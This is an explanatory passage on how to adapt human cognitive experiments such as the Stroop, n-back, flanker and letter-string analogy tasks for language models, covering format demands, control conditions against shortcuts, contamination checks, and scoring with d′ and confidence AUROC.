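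Producing the answer can also be difficult in itself, which makes it an auxiliary demand. Hu and Frank (2024) tested the same knowledge in more and less demanding ways. For analogies, and for reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer, they compared having a model write the answer with having it choose among options. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model for a judgement with measuring the probabilities it assigned to the words. For example, one can ask a model which of "the keys are" and "the keys is" is grammatical, or check which one it assigns a higher probability, which doesn't require it to understand a question about grammar.

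In all four areas, the more demanding method produced lower scores, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters or less training. If an evaluator gives a small and a large model the same demanding format, part of the difference in their scores may come from the format. An ability that seems to appear only in large models may also exist in smaller ones that fail the task because of its format.

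The least demanding method isn't always the best, however. Choosing between two options allows lucky guesses, and a higher probability for the right word may reflect how common a phrase is. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will behave in use should also examine what it writes. Still, Hu and Frank's result is a strong reason not to conclude from a failure in one demanding format that a model lacks the underlying knowledge.

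### Practice becomes examples

Participants usually practise before a human experiment begins. In the Stroop task in *Measuring Misophonia*, a study of people's reactions to unpleasant sounds, they did 30 practice trials, and a reminder of which key stood for which colour stayed on the screen throughout. An experimenter can therefore be fairly confident that later errors don't come from misunderstanding the instructions, but can't assume this about a model that gets one paragraph of instructions and no examples.

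In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Andrew Lampinen (2022) showed how much the adaptation of a task can matter. In a sentence such as "The dogs that the farmer near the barns owns bark," one clause sits inside another, and each verb has to agree with a noun that may be several words away. Earlier work by Yair Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that language models handled such structures less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training.

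Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, much less material than the human participants had received in training. The models then consistently outperformed the people, and they handled deeper nesting than the human experiments had tested. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have performed no better than chance on the hardest structures at first. The original comparison had therefore tested the models without the practice that people received.

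Examples may teach a model the skill that the test is supposed to measure, but the people had also practised the same structures, and they received more help. Lampinen's result supports comparing models and people after both have had a chance to learn the task. It doesn't show that they process nested sentences in the same way.

Giving humans and models the same procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison either. Hu and Lewis tried a version of human practice in which models worked through sequences of four letters and received feedback after each attempt. To begin the real test, a model had to get two sequences in a row right within ten attempts. On 3-back, Llama 3.1 70B then named the right letter only 62 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent after the ordinary worked example. Qwen 1.5 14B never qualified. The corrections included remarks about which letter had appeared two steps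 earlier, and Qwen began copying the style of these remarks in its own answers but named the wrong letter.

### Ink colour becomes a label or a picture

In people, the Stroop effect occurs because reading a word is so well practised that it happens automatically and interferes with naming the ink colour, which is less practised. In a text-only version, the prompt has to state the colour, for example as "the word RED in blue ink". The model reads both the word and the colour as text, so the conflict is over which of two words to report. Models may still make errors on this version, as Hou and colleagues' did, especially the smaller ones, but those errors are not evidence that reading has overpowered colour perception.

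Presenting the words in a picture restores their colour. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, preprint March 2025, published in PNAS Nexus in 2026), the best-known Stroop study of language models, used this method. It mainly tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each picture contained a list of words, and the model had to read them or name their colours. The words matched their colours in some lists, conflicted with them in others and did both in mixed lists (Dolan, *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, 2026). Other lists contained neutral words or rows of X's.

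GPT-4o was right 91 percent of the time on lists of five words with conflicting colours, 57 percent on lists of ten and 15 percent on lists of forty, according to PNAS Nexus' press release, *AI fails classic attention test*. On lists of twenty, it scored 22 percent, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent at twenty words but only 24 percent at forty. On mixed lists, accuracy for the conflicting words dropped to nearly zero. People stay at around 95 percent even in tests lasting up to an hour.

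Accuracy also stayed excellent when words and colours matched, according to the paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*. This is weak evidence that the models were naming colours, because a model that only reads the words gets every matching item right. The rows of X's are a much better control, and performance on them was nearly perfect. The models could therefore identify the colours, and their errors arose when there was a word to read.

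Patel and colleagues attribute the collapse to the transformer architecture, which in their view has no mechanism that can enforce a goal from the outset and suppress a habitual response. In their abstract, they call transformers' capacity for resolving conflict fundamentally limited. The behaviour also fits a narrower explanation. A model names the colours of a long list in a single reply, with its earlier answers still in its context. Once it has mistakenly read a few words instead of naming their colours, those answers may make it more likely to keep reading, much as Gemma's 1-back errors made further 1-back errors more likely. Showing one word per prompt, or inserting correct answers at the start of the list, would help distinguish the two explanations.

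The percentages come from models that are now well out of date, and there appears to be no published rerun on the models of 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller set of tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and reported only slight improvements. Patel told Dolan, "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task," and expected that more training data would let models manage longer lists. He argued that this would be a skill specific to the task, not general control. He may be right, but the Stroop accuracies alone aren't enough to show it.

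GPT-5 could also write a program to identify the colours, and it made no mistakes when it did. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, like a person who blurs their vision to keep from reading. He is right if the test is meant to measure inhibition, but the program is a good solution for someone who only needs the colours.

### Checks before the main test

Researchers adapting a task should first check that the model understands the instructions, and asking it to identify the task isn't enough. When Patel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a picture of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions, it recognised the Stroop task but named only seven colours correctly. It is better to ask the model to apply the rule to a simple case or to state an intermediate step, as Hu and Lewis did when they asked for the earlier letter.

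In De Langis and colleagues' flanker task, models had to respond to the middle letter of strings such as BBCBB. They were almost perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but only about 40 to 60 percent correct when the middle letter conflicted with the rest. Neither following the outer letters nor guessing explains these results on its own, since a model that always followed the outer letters would get every conflicting string wrong, and one that always guessed would get only about half of the other strings right. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have had difficulty with the idea of a centre. A model may also receive BBCBB as two or three tokens instead of five letters. Asking the models to name the middle letter, with no response rule, would have tested both possibilities.

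The next check is an easy-condition gate, a minimum score that a model must reach on the easy trials before researchers interpret its performance on the hard ones. Without this gate, a model that fails both easy and hard trials can look resistant to distraction. In Hou and colleagues' flanker task, models were reliably more distracted than people only among the 18 that reached the minimum score on trials where all the arrows pointed the same way.

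A screening test has to rule out the likely wrong strategies. All eight of Hu and Lewis's models would have passed a 1-back screening test, including those that kept doing 1-back after the instructions changed. In the flanker task, a screening test whose arrows all point the same way would pass a model that responds only to the outer ones. Trials without any distraction, like Patel and colleagues' rows of X's, make a better screening test. For the n-back task, a few short 2-back sequences in which 1-back gives different answers would be enough.

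Evaluators should also use several wordings. De Langis and colleagues combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts, which differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters, and averaged the results over the 30 versions. The spread is worth reporting as well as the average. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gives words new definitions and measures how strongly the old meaning interferes. Interference was 1.8 times as large when the prompt presented the new definition as a rule of a game as when it came in a technical document. The order of the answer options can also matter, and Luo (2025) balanced it across trials in a set of visual conflict tasks.

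Researchers should choose the wordings before seeing the scores, since picking the best of 30 afterwards would overstate the model's ability. Each version also has to preserve the task, so scores from Hu and Lewis's recitation format shouldn't be averaged with the others.

Researchers should report scores by position in the test, because an average can hide changes in performance along the way. De Langis and colleagues adapted the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which a participant works out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People need about two trials to find the new rule. The models were right on only 27 to 44 percent of trials, and all of them got worse as the conversation grew longer. This task has to run in one continuous conversation because participants need the feedback from earlier trials. When earlier trials are not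 supposed to influence later ones, researchers can avoid this decline by starting a new conversation for each trial.

Finally, researchers adapting a task need to keep the model's full replies and a record of any tools it used. Some models that Patel and colleagues tested wrote code only some of the time, so a single accuracy figure could combine results from two quite different ways of doing the task.

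## New items and control conditions

A model can understand the instructions, answer in the right format and give the correct answer without using the ability the task is meant to test. The item or a close variant may have been in its training data, as Wason's card problem may well have been in GPT-3's. The model may also rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the correct answer in one set of items but is unrelated to the construct. Researchers can rule out memory of particular items by writing new ones, but this doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a program that generates a thousand new items may build the same shortcut into all of them. To detect a shortcut, researchers need a control condition in which it leads to a wrong answer.

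### Clever Hans and Mitchell's six principles

Psychologists who study animals and infants have dealt with this problem for over a century. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* retells their standard cautionary tale about Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards. Observers suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

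Testing Hans without his trainer ruled out signals from the trainer, but not from whoever was asking the question. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst therefore varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been watching for slight changes of expression that showed when to stop tapping. Questioners made them unintentionally, and Pfungst could not suppress his own. The sums were no harder than before, so a horse that could add would still have answered correctly. A good control for a language model likewise removes only the suspected help and keeps the problem equally hard.

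Mitchell published her six principles for evaluating AI models in *AI Magazine* in 2026. In short, they tell evaluators to:

1. watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in whatever they are testing;
2. doubt hypotheses, including their own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour;
3. vary the items to test robustness and generalisation;
4. be curious about the mechanisms behind a performance;
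5. distinguish performance from competence;
6. analyse the types of error, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell thinks the second is perhaps the most important and that AI evaluators largely ignore it. Her other example shows that a control may itself need controls. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in the other scene instead, infants preferred the puppet that pushed it down. J. K. Hamlin, the original study's first author, replied in 2015 that subtle differences in the new scenes might have kept infants from seeing that the climber had a goal. A replication across 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. The best-known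 dispute about analogies in language models began similarly, with a striking result, a control, and then an objection to the control.

### The letter-string dispute

In a letter-string analogy, a solver sees one string change and has to change another in the same way. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people change i j k l to i j k m, because they see the last letter move one step along the alphabet. But i j k e is also defensible, under the rule "replace the last letter with e", so researchers have to decide which answer counts as correct.

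Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Some problems required generalising further, for example to a string with doubled letters or in reverse order. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most problem types. It also did about as well as people or better on three other kinds of analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without specific training. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the study with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the main effects on at least the number puzzles. Their replication shows that the result was not peculiar to GPT-3, but it can't rule out contamination because it used the same puzzles.

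The first challenge came from Hodel and West's *Response* (2023), which used a scrambled alphabet and, in some problems, steps of two letters instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, carried out a larger test with people and three GPT models. Some of their alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. One of their prompts gives an alphabet in which b and u have changed places, so u follows a near the beginning and b comes between t and v. If a u c d changes to a u c e, then i j k l should change to i j k m. (The ordinary alphabet happens to give the same answer here, so a solver who ignored the new order would still be right.)

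On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75 percent of the time, GPT-3 49 percent, GPT-4 45 percent and GPT-3.5 35 percent. People did about equally well on every alphabet, but the models did worse on the altered ones and worst on the symbols. This difference was smaller on harder problems. When a problem combined three kinds of generalisation, people were right 26 percent of the time and the models between 8 and 20 percent, so an altered alphabet could not lower scores much further.

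Webb, Holyoak and Lu responded in an April 2024 preprint, published in 2025 as *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that the altered alphabets had introduced an auxiliary demand. To work with an unfamiliar order, a solver has to convert letters into positions. This requires precise counting, which language models were known to do badly. Webb and colleagues used a thoroughly scrambled alphabet from Hodel and West that contains the stretch k w b f z t and, later, q a h v g m. In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. Since m comes two places after v, the last letter moves two steps, from f to t, and the answer is k w b t.

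GPT-4 alone got 21.7 percent of such problems right. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people, with no statistically significant difference. On the k w b f problem, it wrote a program that looked up the positions of the letters in the first pair of strings (12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17), found that the last position had gone up by two, and applied the same change to the new string. Nobody had told it to use code in this way or that positions mattered. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, its accuracy fell to 22.5 percent. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing without code helped somewhat, but it still did worse than people.

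Webb and colleagues' 2024 preprint also reports two tests for contamination, because Hodel and West had published their problems before December 2023, when the training data for this version of GPT-4 ended. With code, GPT-4 did almost equally well on a completely new alphabet. Without code, an older version whose training data ended in April 2023, before the problems appeared, did about as badly as the newer one. Memory of the published problems is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement.

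In the preprint, GPT-4 with code did about as well as people but still made 50 errors on 120 problems. Nine of those errors came from the ten problems that required it to extend a sequence by a step of two. In all nine, it assumed a step of one and didn't use code to measure the step. Webb and colleagues take this as more evidence that counting was the obstacle. A critic could reply that noticing the size of the step is part of finding the relation, and so part of the analogy.

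### Was counting the whole problem?

Difficulty with counting explains failures on two-step problems better than failures on one-step problems, where the solver only has to find the next letter in a list printed in the prompt. Lewis and Mitchell had tested this skill separately by giving the models an altered alphabet and asking which letter came after or before a given one. Accuracy was generally quite high, but the same models did much worse on analogies with those alphabets.

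Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct comparison in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024 on the same kinds of problem in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Participants | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
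|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children were no better than most of the models on the Latin alphabet, but their performance did not drop when the alphabet changed. This shows that people can transfer analogies to a new alphabet without being highly skilled at them. A comparison with adults alone would have left this open.

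Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models which letter came one or two places before or after another. Llama did well on the Latin and Greek alphabets and badly on the symbols, just as it had on the analogies. Webb and colleagues' explanation therefore fits Llama but not Claude, which found the letters about equally well in all three alphabets while its analogy score dropped from 68 to 46 percent. Claude apparently had the information but didn't use it reliably within an analogy. However, the models could write only ten tokens per answer, so none of them could work through the alphabet step by step, as a person can.

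Lewis and Mitchell also varied a task from the 2023 study that doesn't involve an alphabet, a three-by-three matrix of digits with the last cell missing. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented the task, so GPT-3 is unlikely to have seen it in training. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell to random places in the matrix, people's accuracy rose from 72 to 77 percent, but GPT-4's fell from 81 to 48 percent, although GPT-4 could always point out the empty cell in a simple matrix when asked. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected people or models. Counting doesn't obviously explain the drop in accuracy when the empty cell moved, but the models may have depended on having it at the end, where the answer is simply the next piece of text.

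In the story analogies, solvers had to choose which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct story often also matched the third story's sentences one by one, so a solver could choose it without considering causes. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove this match, GPT-4's accuracy seemed to fall more than people's did. GPT-4 was also sensitive to the order of the two choices. In Webb, Holyoak and Lu's own data, it was right on 16 of the 18 problems when the correct story came first and on 11 when the correct story came second.

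Lewis and Mitchell showed that the GPT models' success depended on details that make little difference to people. This is strong evidence against the robust ability that the 2023 result suggested, but weaker evidence that the models had memorised their original answers, since a solver can have a general skill that works only with a familiar ordering. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 with a programming tool could find rules in alphabets it had never seen, which is hard to explain as mimicry. Whether this counts as GPT-4's own analogical reasoning depends on what an evaluator is testing, as with GPT-5's program for the Stroop task. Webb and colleagues agree that behaviour alone can't settle the matter, and they point to early evidence of relational structure inside models.

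All these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published results of the altered-alphabet test for the leading models of 2026. The drop may well have disappeared in models that reason at length before answering, since they can work through a list in writing. The recent evidence comes from small open models tested on the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that, after two examples, two such models largely solved problems in which the last letter moves forward. They did worse when the first letter moved back. On those problems, the Gemma model given two examples got the changed letter right only 24 percent of the time but always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

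### Correct grids from unintended rules

Evaluators can also look for shortcuts by asking for the rule as well as the answer. Mitchell's group did this with ConceptARC, a simpler relative of François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In both, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) groups its problems by concept, such as "inside and outside", so that a solver must apply each concept in many settings. When the benchmark appeared, people did far better on it than any program.

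In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on the 480 test grids. The models received each grid as an array of numbers, with a different number for each colour. At medium reasoning effort, o3 produced the correct grid 77 percent of the time, Gemini 66 percent and Claude 60 percent. People, who saw the grids as pictures, were correct 73 percent of the time.

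Beger and colleagues then judged whether each rule the solvers gave was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. In one problem, the correct output is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to take the numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gave the correct output, but it does not depend on position, and a person looking at colours could not have used it because colours have no numerical order.

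When the models could use programming tools and produced a correct grid, o3 and Gemini stated the intended rule a little over 70 percent of the time and Claude 80 percent. The human figure was 91 percent, but it excludes the 19 percent of correct human solutions for which the researchers had no usable rule. With those included, only 74 percent of correct human solutions came with a clearly intended rule, about the same as for o3. It is safer to compare the rules that were definitely unintended or wrong, which came with about 7 percent of correct solutions from people and 27 percent from o3. This difference would vanish only if almost all the missing human rules were unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, but the true size of the gap is uncertain.

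Nobody has tested people on arrays of numbers, so we also don't know what they would do. They might take some of the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score to humanlike abstraction, which earlier researchers had drawn from tests with the same numbers.

A model may also state a different rule from the one it used. For each model, the stated rule matched the grid it produced in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers could judge, whether the grid was right or wrong. The rules are therefore informative, but changing the items would be a better test. If the numbers were assigned to different colours, Claude's rule would usually pick the wrong colour, whereas "take the middle one" would still work. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on the original ARC and its successor suggest that models have overfitted to the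 standard numbers.

Mitchell's group revised the study for the 2026 NeurIPS conference and centred it on performance and competence. The results with images show why accuracy can overstate or understate a model's ability. Even with tools, o3 produced only 29 percent of the grids correctly, but it stated the intended rule for 40 percent. For Gemini, the figures were 6 and 24 percent. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could identify the right rule and still produce the wrong grid.

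Even in the text version, producing the grid can be an auxiliary demand. On counting problems, where the output is often a short row or column, o3 was right 80 percent of the time and people 61 percent. On problems about removing stray cells from a pattern, where the solver has to reproduce the rest of the grid, o3 was right 47 percent of the time and people 89 percent. An evaluator who ignored the size of the output might conclude that o3 understood number much better than pattern.

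### Varying structure, wording and task together

A control that changes one feature can miss a shortcut that works only with certain combinations of features. CogEval, a protocol that Ida Momennejad and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by varying several features at once. They used it to test planning in eight models, including GPT-4. Each problem described a network of places or people, and the model had to find a route through it. The researchers varied the network's structure, the wording of its description and the task condition, such as whether part of the network changed after the model had read about it.

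A model that finds the way from room 1 to room 4 when the rooms lie in a line may have understood the connections, or it may just be counting upwards. Counting fails if the rooms have random numbers, and following the order of the sentences fails if the network branches. If a door closes after the description, a model that repeats the first route it found will give an impossible one. A model that understands the connections should cope with all of these changes, as long as the network is no larger. Momennejad and colleagues found that models did reasonably well on a few problems with simple structures, but elsewhere they invented connections or went round in loops. These results are for models from 2023, but the design is still useful.

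Sunayana Rane and colleagues (2025) took their controls from research on animals, with transitive inference as their case study. Transitive inference means working out from "A beats B" and "B beats C" that A beats C. In the usual animal experiment, there are five items, and the animal learns only the neighbouring pairs:

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E

Experimenters test B against D because the pair is new and each item has won once and lost once in training. A against E would be a bad test, because A has always won and E has always lost, so an animal could choose A for its record alone. Even B against D isn't conclusive, because B may have gained some value from appearing alongside A, and D may have lost some from appearing alongside E.

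The same reasoning applies to a text version, but a language model can use other shortcuts. If the items are an elephant, a dog and a mouse, it can rank them by size without the premises, so the names should be invented. If the premises always run from largest to smallest, the item mentioned earlier is always the larger, so the premises should appear in random order. Half of them should also use "is smaller than", or the first name in each sentence will always be the larger item. Researchers have altered false-belief stories for similar reasons.

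### A procedure for generating items

Letter-string problems are a convenient example of how to build such a test. An evaluator would first list the shortcuts that might work, then have a program generate matched problems, some of which can't be solved correctly with those shortcuts. The table uses Lewis and Mitchell's alphabet with b and u exchanged. The shortcut is to use the ordinary alphabet instead. In the first three rows, the example is f g h i changing to f g h j.

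| Condition | Problem | Correct answer | Answer from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | q r s t | q r s u | q r s u |
| Exchanged alphabet, shortcut works | k l m n | k l m o | k l m o |
| Exchanged alphabet, shortcut fails | q r s t | q r s b | q r s u |
| Exchanged alphabet, lookup only | Which letter follows t? | b | u |
| Exchanged alphabet, order irrelevant (f g h i changes to f g h i i) | q r s t | q r s t t | q r s t t |

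The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. Both use the strange alphabet, the same length of string and a single step, but only in the third does ignoring the alphabet produce an error. A model that answers q r s b has used the order in the prompt. If it answers q r s u, the lookup question helps explain why. A model that can't identify b as the letter after t has trouble with the alphabet itself, as Llama did with the symbols. One that correctly identifies b but still answers q r s u resembles Claude in Stevenson and colleagues' study. If the model also fails the last row, where the alphabet is irrelevant, something else about the prompt is probably causing the error.

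New items need more than new letters in an old template. The program should produce a new alphabet for each batch, and the evaluator should keep some batches private. Where possible, it's worth repeating Webb and colleagues' check with an older model whose training data ended before the items appeared. These steps don't make the type of problem new, because a model may have practised on thousands of similar puzzles. That hardly matters if the aim is to find out whether it can solve them. But to claim that it can handle something unfamiliar, an evaluator needs a new kind of task, as the digit matrices were in 2023.

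Matching difficulty takes care. Swapping several different pairs of letters keeps the result from depending on one pair, such as b and u. A tokenizer may also split symbols differently from letters. Stevenson and colleagues showed people the Greek characters but gave the models the letters' names written out, because the models could list them in that form.

Finally, researchers should also give the new items to people, since only their answers can show whether the conditions are equally hard for them. People may also write q r s u out of habit, in which case a similar mistake by a model is not evidence of a weakness specific to models. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people did well on the symbol alphabets in the simplest problems, but their accuracy dropped substantially when the problem required one further generalisation. Without the human data, researchers could easily have attributed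 all of the models' difficulty with those harder problems to a weakness in the models. The choice of participants also matters, since Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the simplest of the original problems than the students whom GPT-3 had outperformed.

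## Scoring answers, errors and confidence against people

A researcher has to decide what counts as a model's answer and how to turn many answers into a score. Either decision can change how the model compares with people. For example, a model that seems incapable of a task based on what it writes may look fairly good at it when the researcher instead uses the probabilities it assigns to possible answers.

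### Written answers, probabilities and reasoning

Suppose that in a 2-back test a model gives MATCH a probability of 40 percent at every target and 10 percent at every other letter, with the rest going to NO MATCH. If the researcher has switched off the randomness in its output, the model always writes the more probable answer, which here is NO MATCH every time. Its probabilities still distinguish targets from other letters perfectly, so a researcher asking whether the model has any information about which letters are targets should look at the probabilities rather than its written answers.

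*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) showed early on that these read-outs can disagree. Like Hu and Frank a year later, Hu and Levy compared directly measuring the probabilities of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", with asking the model about them. They tested three models from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 series.

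The direct method nearly always gave the best results. The two kinds of measurement agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when given both sentences at once than when given each one alone, so some of their errors came from the form of the question. Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a rule of grammar even if it fails when asked about it.

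They suggested treating a model's sentence probabilities as its competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued in 2023 that this distinction doesn't apply to language models. A person can correct a slip given more time, he reasoned, but more time doesn't change how a model computes its next-word probabilities, so its errors are failures of competence. This argument is weaker now that models often correct themselves by reasoning in writing.

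Hu and Levy's proposal suits grammar better than most cognitive tasks. A model can assign a probability to a sentence without any instructions, but the probability it assigns to MATCH can be interpreted only if it has understood the rules of the 2-back task.

Letting a model reason before it answers changes how it reaches the answer, and the answer's probability no longer indicates how close the decision was. In a 2-back task, for example, once the model has written that the current letter and the letter two places back are both R, it will give MATCH a probability close to 100 percent, even if it has misidentified the earlier letter. A researcher can recover some of the lost information by having the model reason through the same item many times and counting how often it reaches each answer.

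The choice also depends on how much access researchers have to a model. With closed models, they often have only the written answers. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users of one of its models look up the probability of a word of their choosing.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Two responders can have the same percent correct but answer very differently. For example, an n-back test might have 20 targets and 40 non-targets. Ana answers MATCH to 10 of the targets (hits) and 5 of the non-targets (false alarms). Ben answers MATCH to all 20 targets and 15 of the non-targets. Each gets 45 of the 60 letters right, or 75 percent, but Ana is much more reluctant to answer MATCH.

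The measure d′ separates this reluctance from the ability to tell targets and non-targets apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 16 percent becomes about −1. In the theory behind d′, each letter gives the responder some evidence for a match, and the responder answers MATCH whenever that evidence exceeds a cut-off. d′ is the distance between the average evidence for targets and for non-targets. Moving the cut-off changes both rates but not d′, if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width.

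Ben's hit rate is 100 percent, for which z is infinite. Researchers therefore adjust the rates slightly. Hou and colleagues add .5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials, which gives these results:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 75% | 75% |
| Adjusted hit rate | 10.5/21 = .500 | 20.5/21 = .976 |
| Adjusted false-alarm rate | 5.5/41 = .134 | 15.5/41 = .378 |
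| z(hit rate) | 0 | 1.98 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.11 | −0.31 |
| d′ | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Ben is much better at telling the letters apart, and his false alarms come from a low cut-off. However, this conclusion is fragile with so few trials, since missing a single target would have lowered his d′ to about 1.8. When there are more non-targets than targets, the adjustment also gives a positive d′ to someone who always answers NO MATCH. On this test, that person would get about 0.3 instead of 0, so a small positive value is not evidence of any ability.

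A single d′ also combines false alarms on lures with false alarms on ordinary non-targets, so it doesn't replace separate scores for each kind of letter.

### Confidence and type-2 AUROC

In many experiments, participants also rate their confidence in each answer. Psychologists call a judgement about one's own answer a type-2 judgement. The type-2 AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

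Suppose a model answers five questions. It gets three right, with confidence of 90, 80 and 60 percent, and two wrong, with confidence of 70 and 60 percent. Of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has higher confidence in four, lower confidence in one, and equal confidence in one. A tie counts as half, so the type-2 AUROC is 4.5/6, or .75. A value of 1 would mean that every correct answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and .5 is chance.

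A model's AUROC is separate from whether it is overconfident. The model in the example is right 60 percent of the time but is 72 percent confident on average, so it is overconfident by 12 points. If it had reported 60 percent for every answer, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy, but its AUROC would have been .5, and nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. The AUROC is undefined for a model that gets every answer right or every answer wrong.

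### CogBattery's comparison with people

Hou and colleagues used these measures in CogBattery to compare the errors of 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with those of people. They took the human data for each of the 13 paradigms from an earlier study, usually with a separate record for each participant. The Stroop data came from 521 people and the confidence ratings from 181. The models gave one answer at each step, with random sampling turned off. Three of them reasoned before answering, and the rest answered directly.

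In the 2-back task, the models showed the same lure effect as people but accepted far more ordinary non-targets, with a false-alarm rate of .328 compared with .071 for people. The rate was above the human average in 39 of the 54 models. Excluding the 16 models that gave nearly the same answer to every letter hardly reduced the difference. The models also barely distinguished targets from lures, with a hit rate only 5 percentage points higher than their false-alarm rate on lures, compared with 37 points for people. Only the three models that reasoned before answering did better than people on this measure.

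When people accept a lure, they have usually remembered the recent letters but confused their positions. Many of these models accepted letters that were not lures, so confusion about position is unlikely to explain all their errors.

The Stroop results also show why the type of error matters. When the word and the colour label agreed, the models were right 92.6 percent of the time and people 97.6 percent. When they conflicted, the models' accuracy fell to 55.5 percent and people's to 92.5 percent. The models answered with the word on 37.6 percent of the conflicting trials, so most of their errors were of this type rather than guesses or unusable answers. Every model family showed more interference than people, although people saw real colours and the models read labels.

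On some memory tasks, comparing models' scores with people's reveals little about memory. In the California Verbal Learning Test, participants try to recall a list of 16 words over five rounds. People recalled 7.2 words in the first round and gained about 1.5 words per round. Models started at 13.5 and did not improve, but they had little to learn because the list was still in their input. Surprisingly, when asked whether words had been on the list, models wrongly accepted 28 percent of those that had not, compared with 4 percent for people.

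In the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task, participants study lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and often falsely remember a related word that was not there, such as "sleep". People who had not been warned about this accepted 76.5 percent of such words, while models accepted only 45.1 percent. The models' apparent advantage came largely from the many models that could not reliably tell studied words from unrelated new ones. Among the 21 that could, the extra tendency to accept related words was close to that of people.

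Again with the text in view, models identified the sources of quoted information more accurately than people, but they did worse on false-belief stories. Models' accuracy also fell less steeply than people's as questions about what one person thinks another thinks increased to seven levels. Hou and colleagues don't interpret this as better social reasoning, because the difference in accuracy between these questions and the control questions was inconsistent across levels.

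### Confidence in words, in probabilities and in bets

Hou and colleagues compared the confidence of language models and people on two-choice questions in French. On average, the models were right 65.9 percent of the time and had a confidence of 85.9 percent, while people were right 72.2 percent of the time and had a confidence of 79.3 percent. Only 21 of the 54 models were individually both less accurate and more confident than people.

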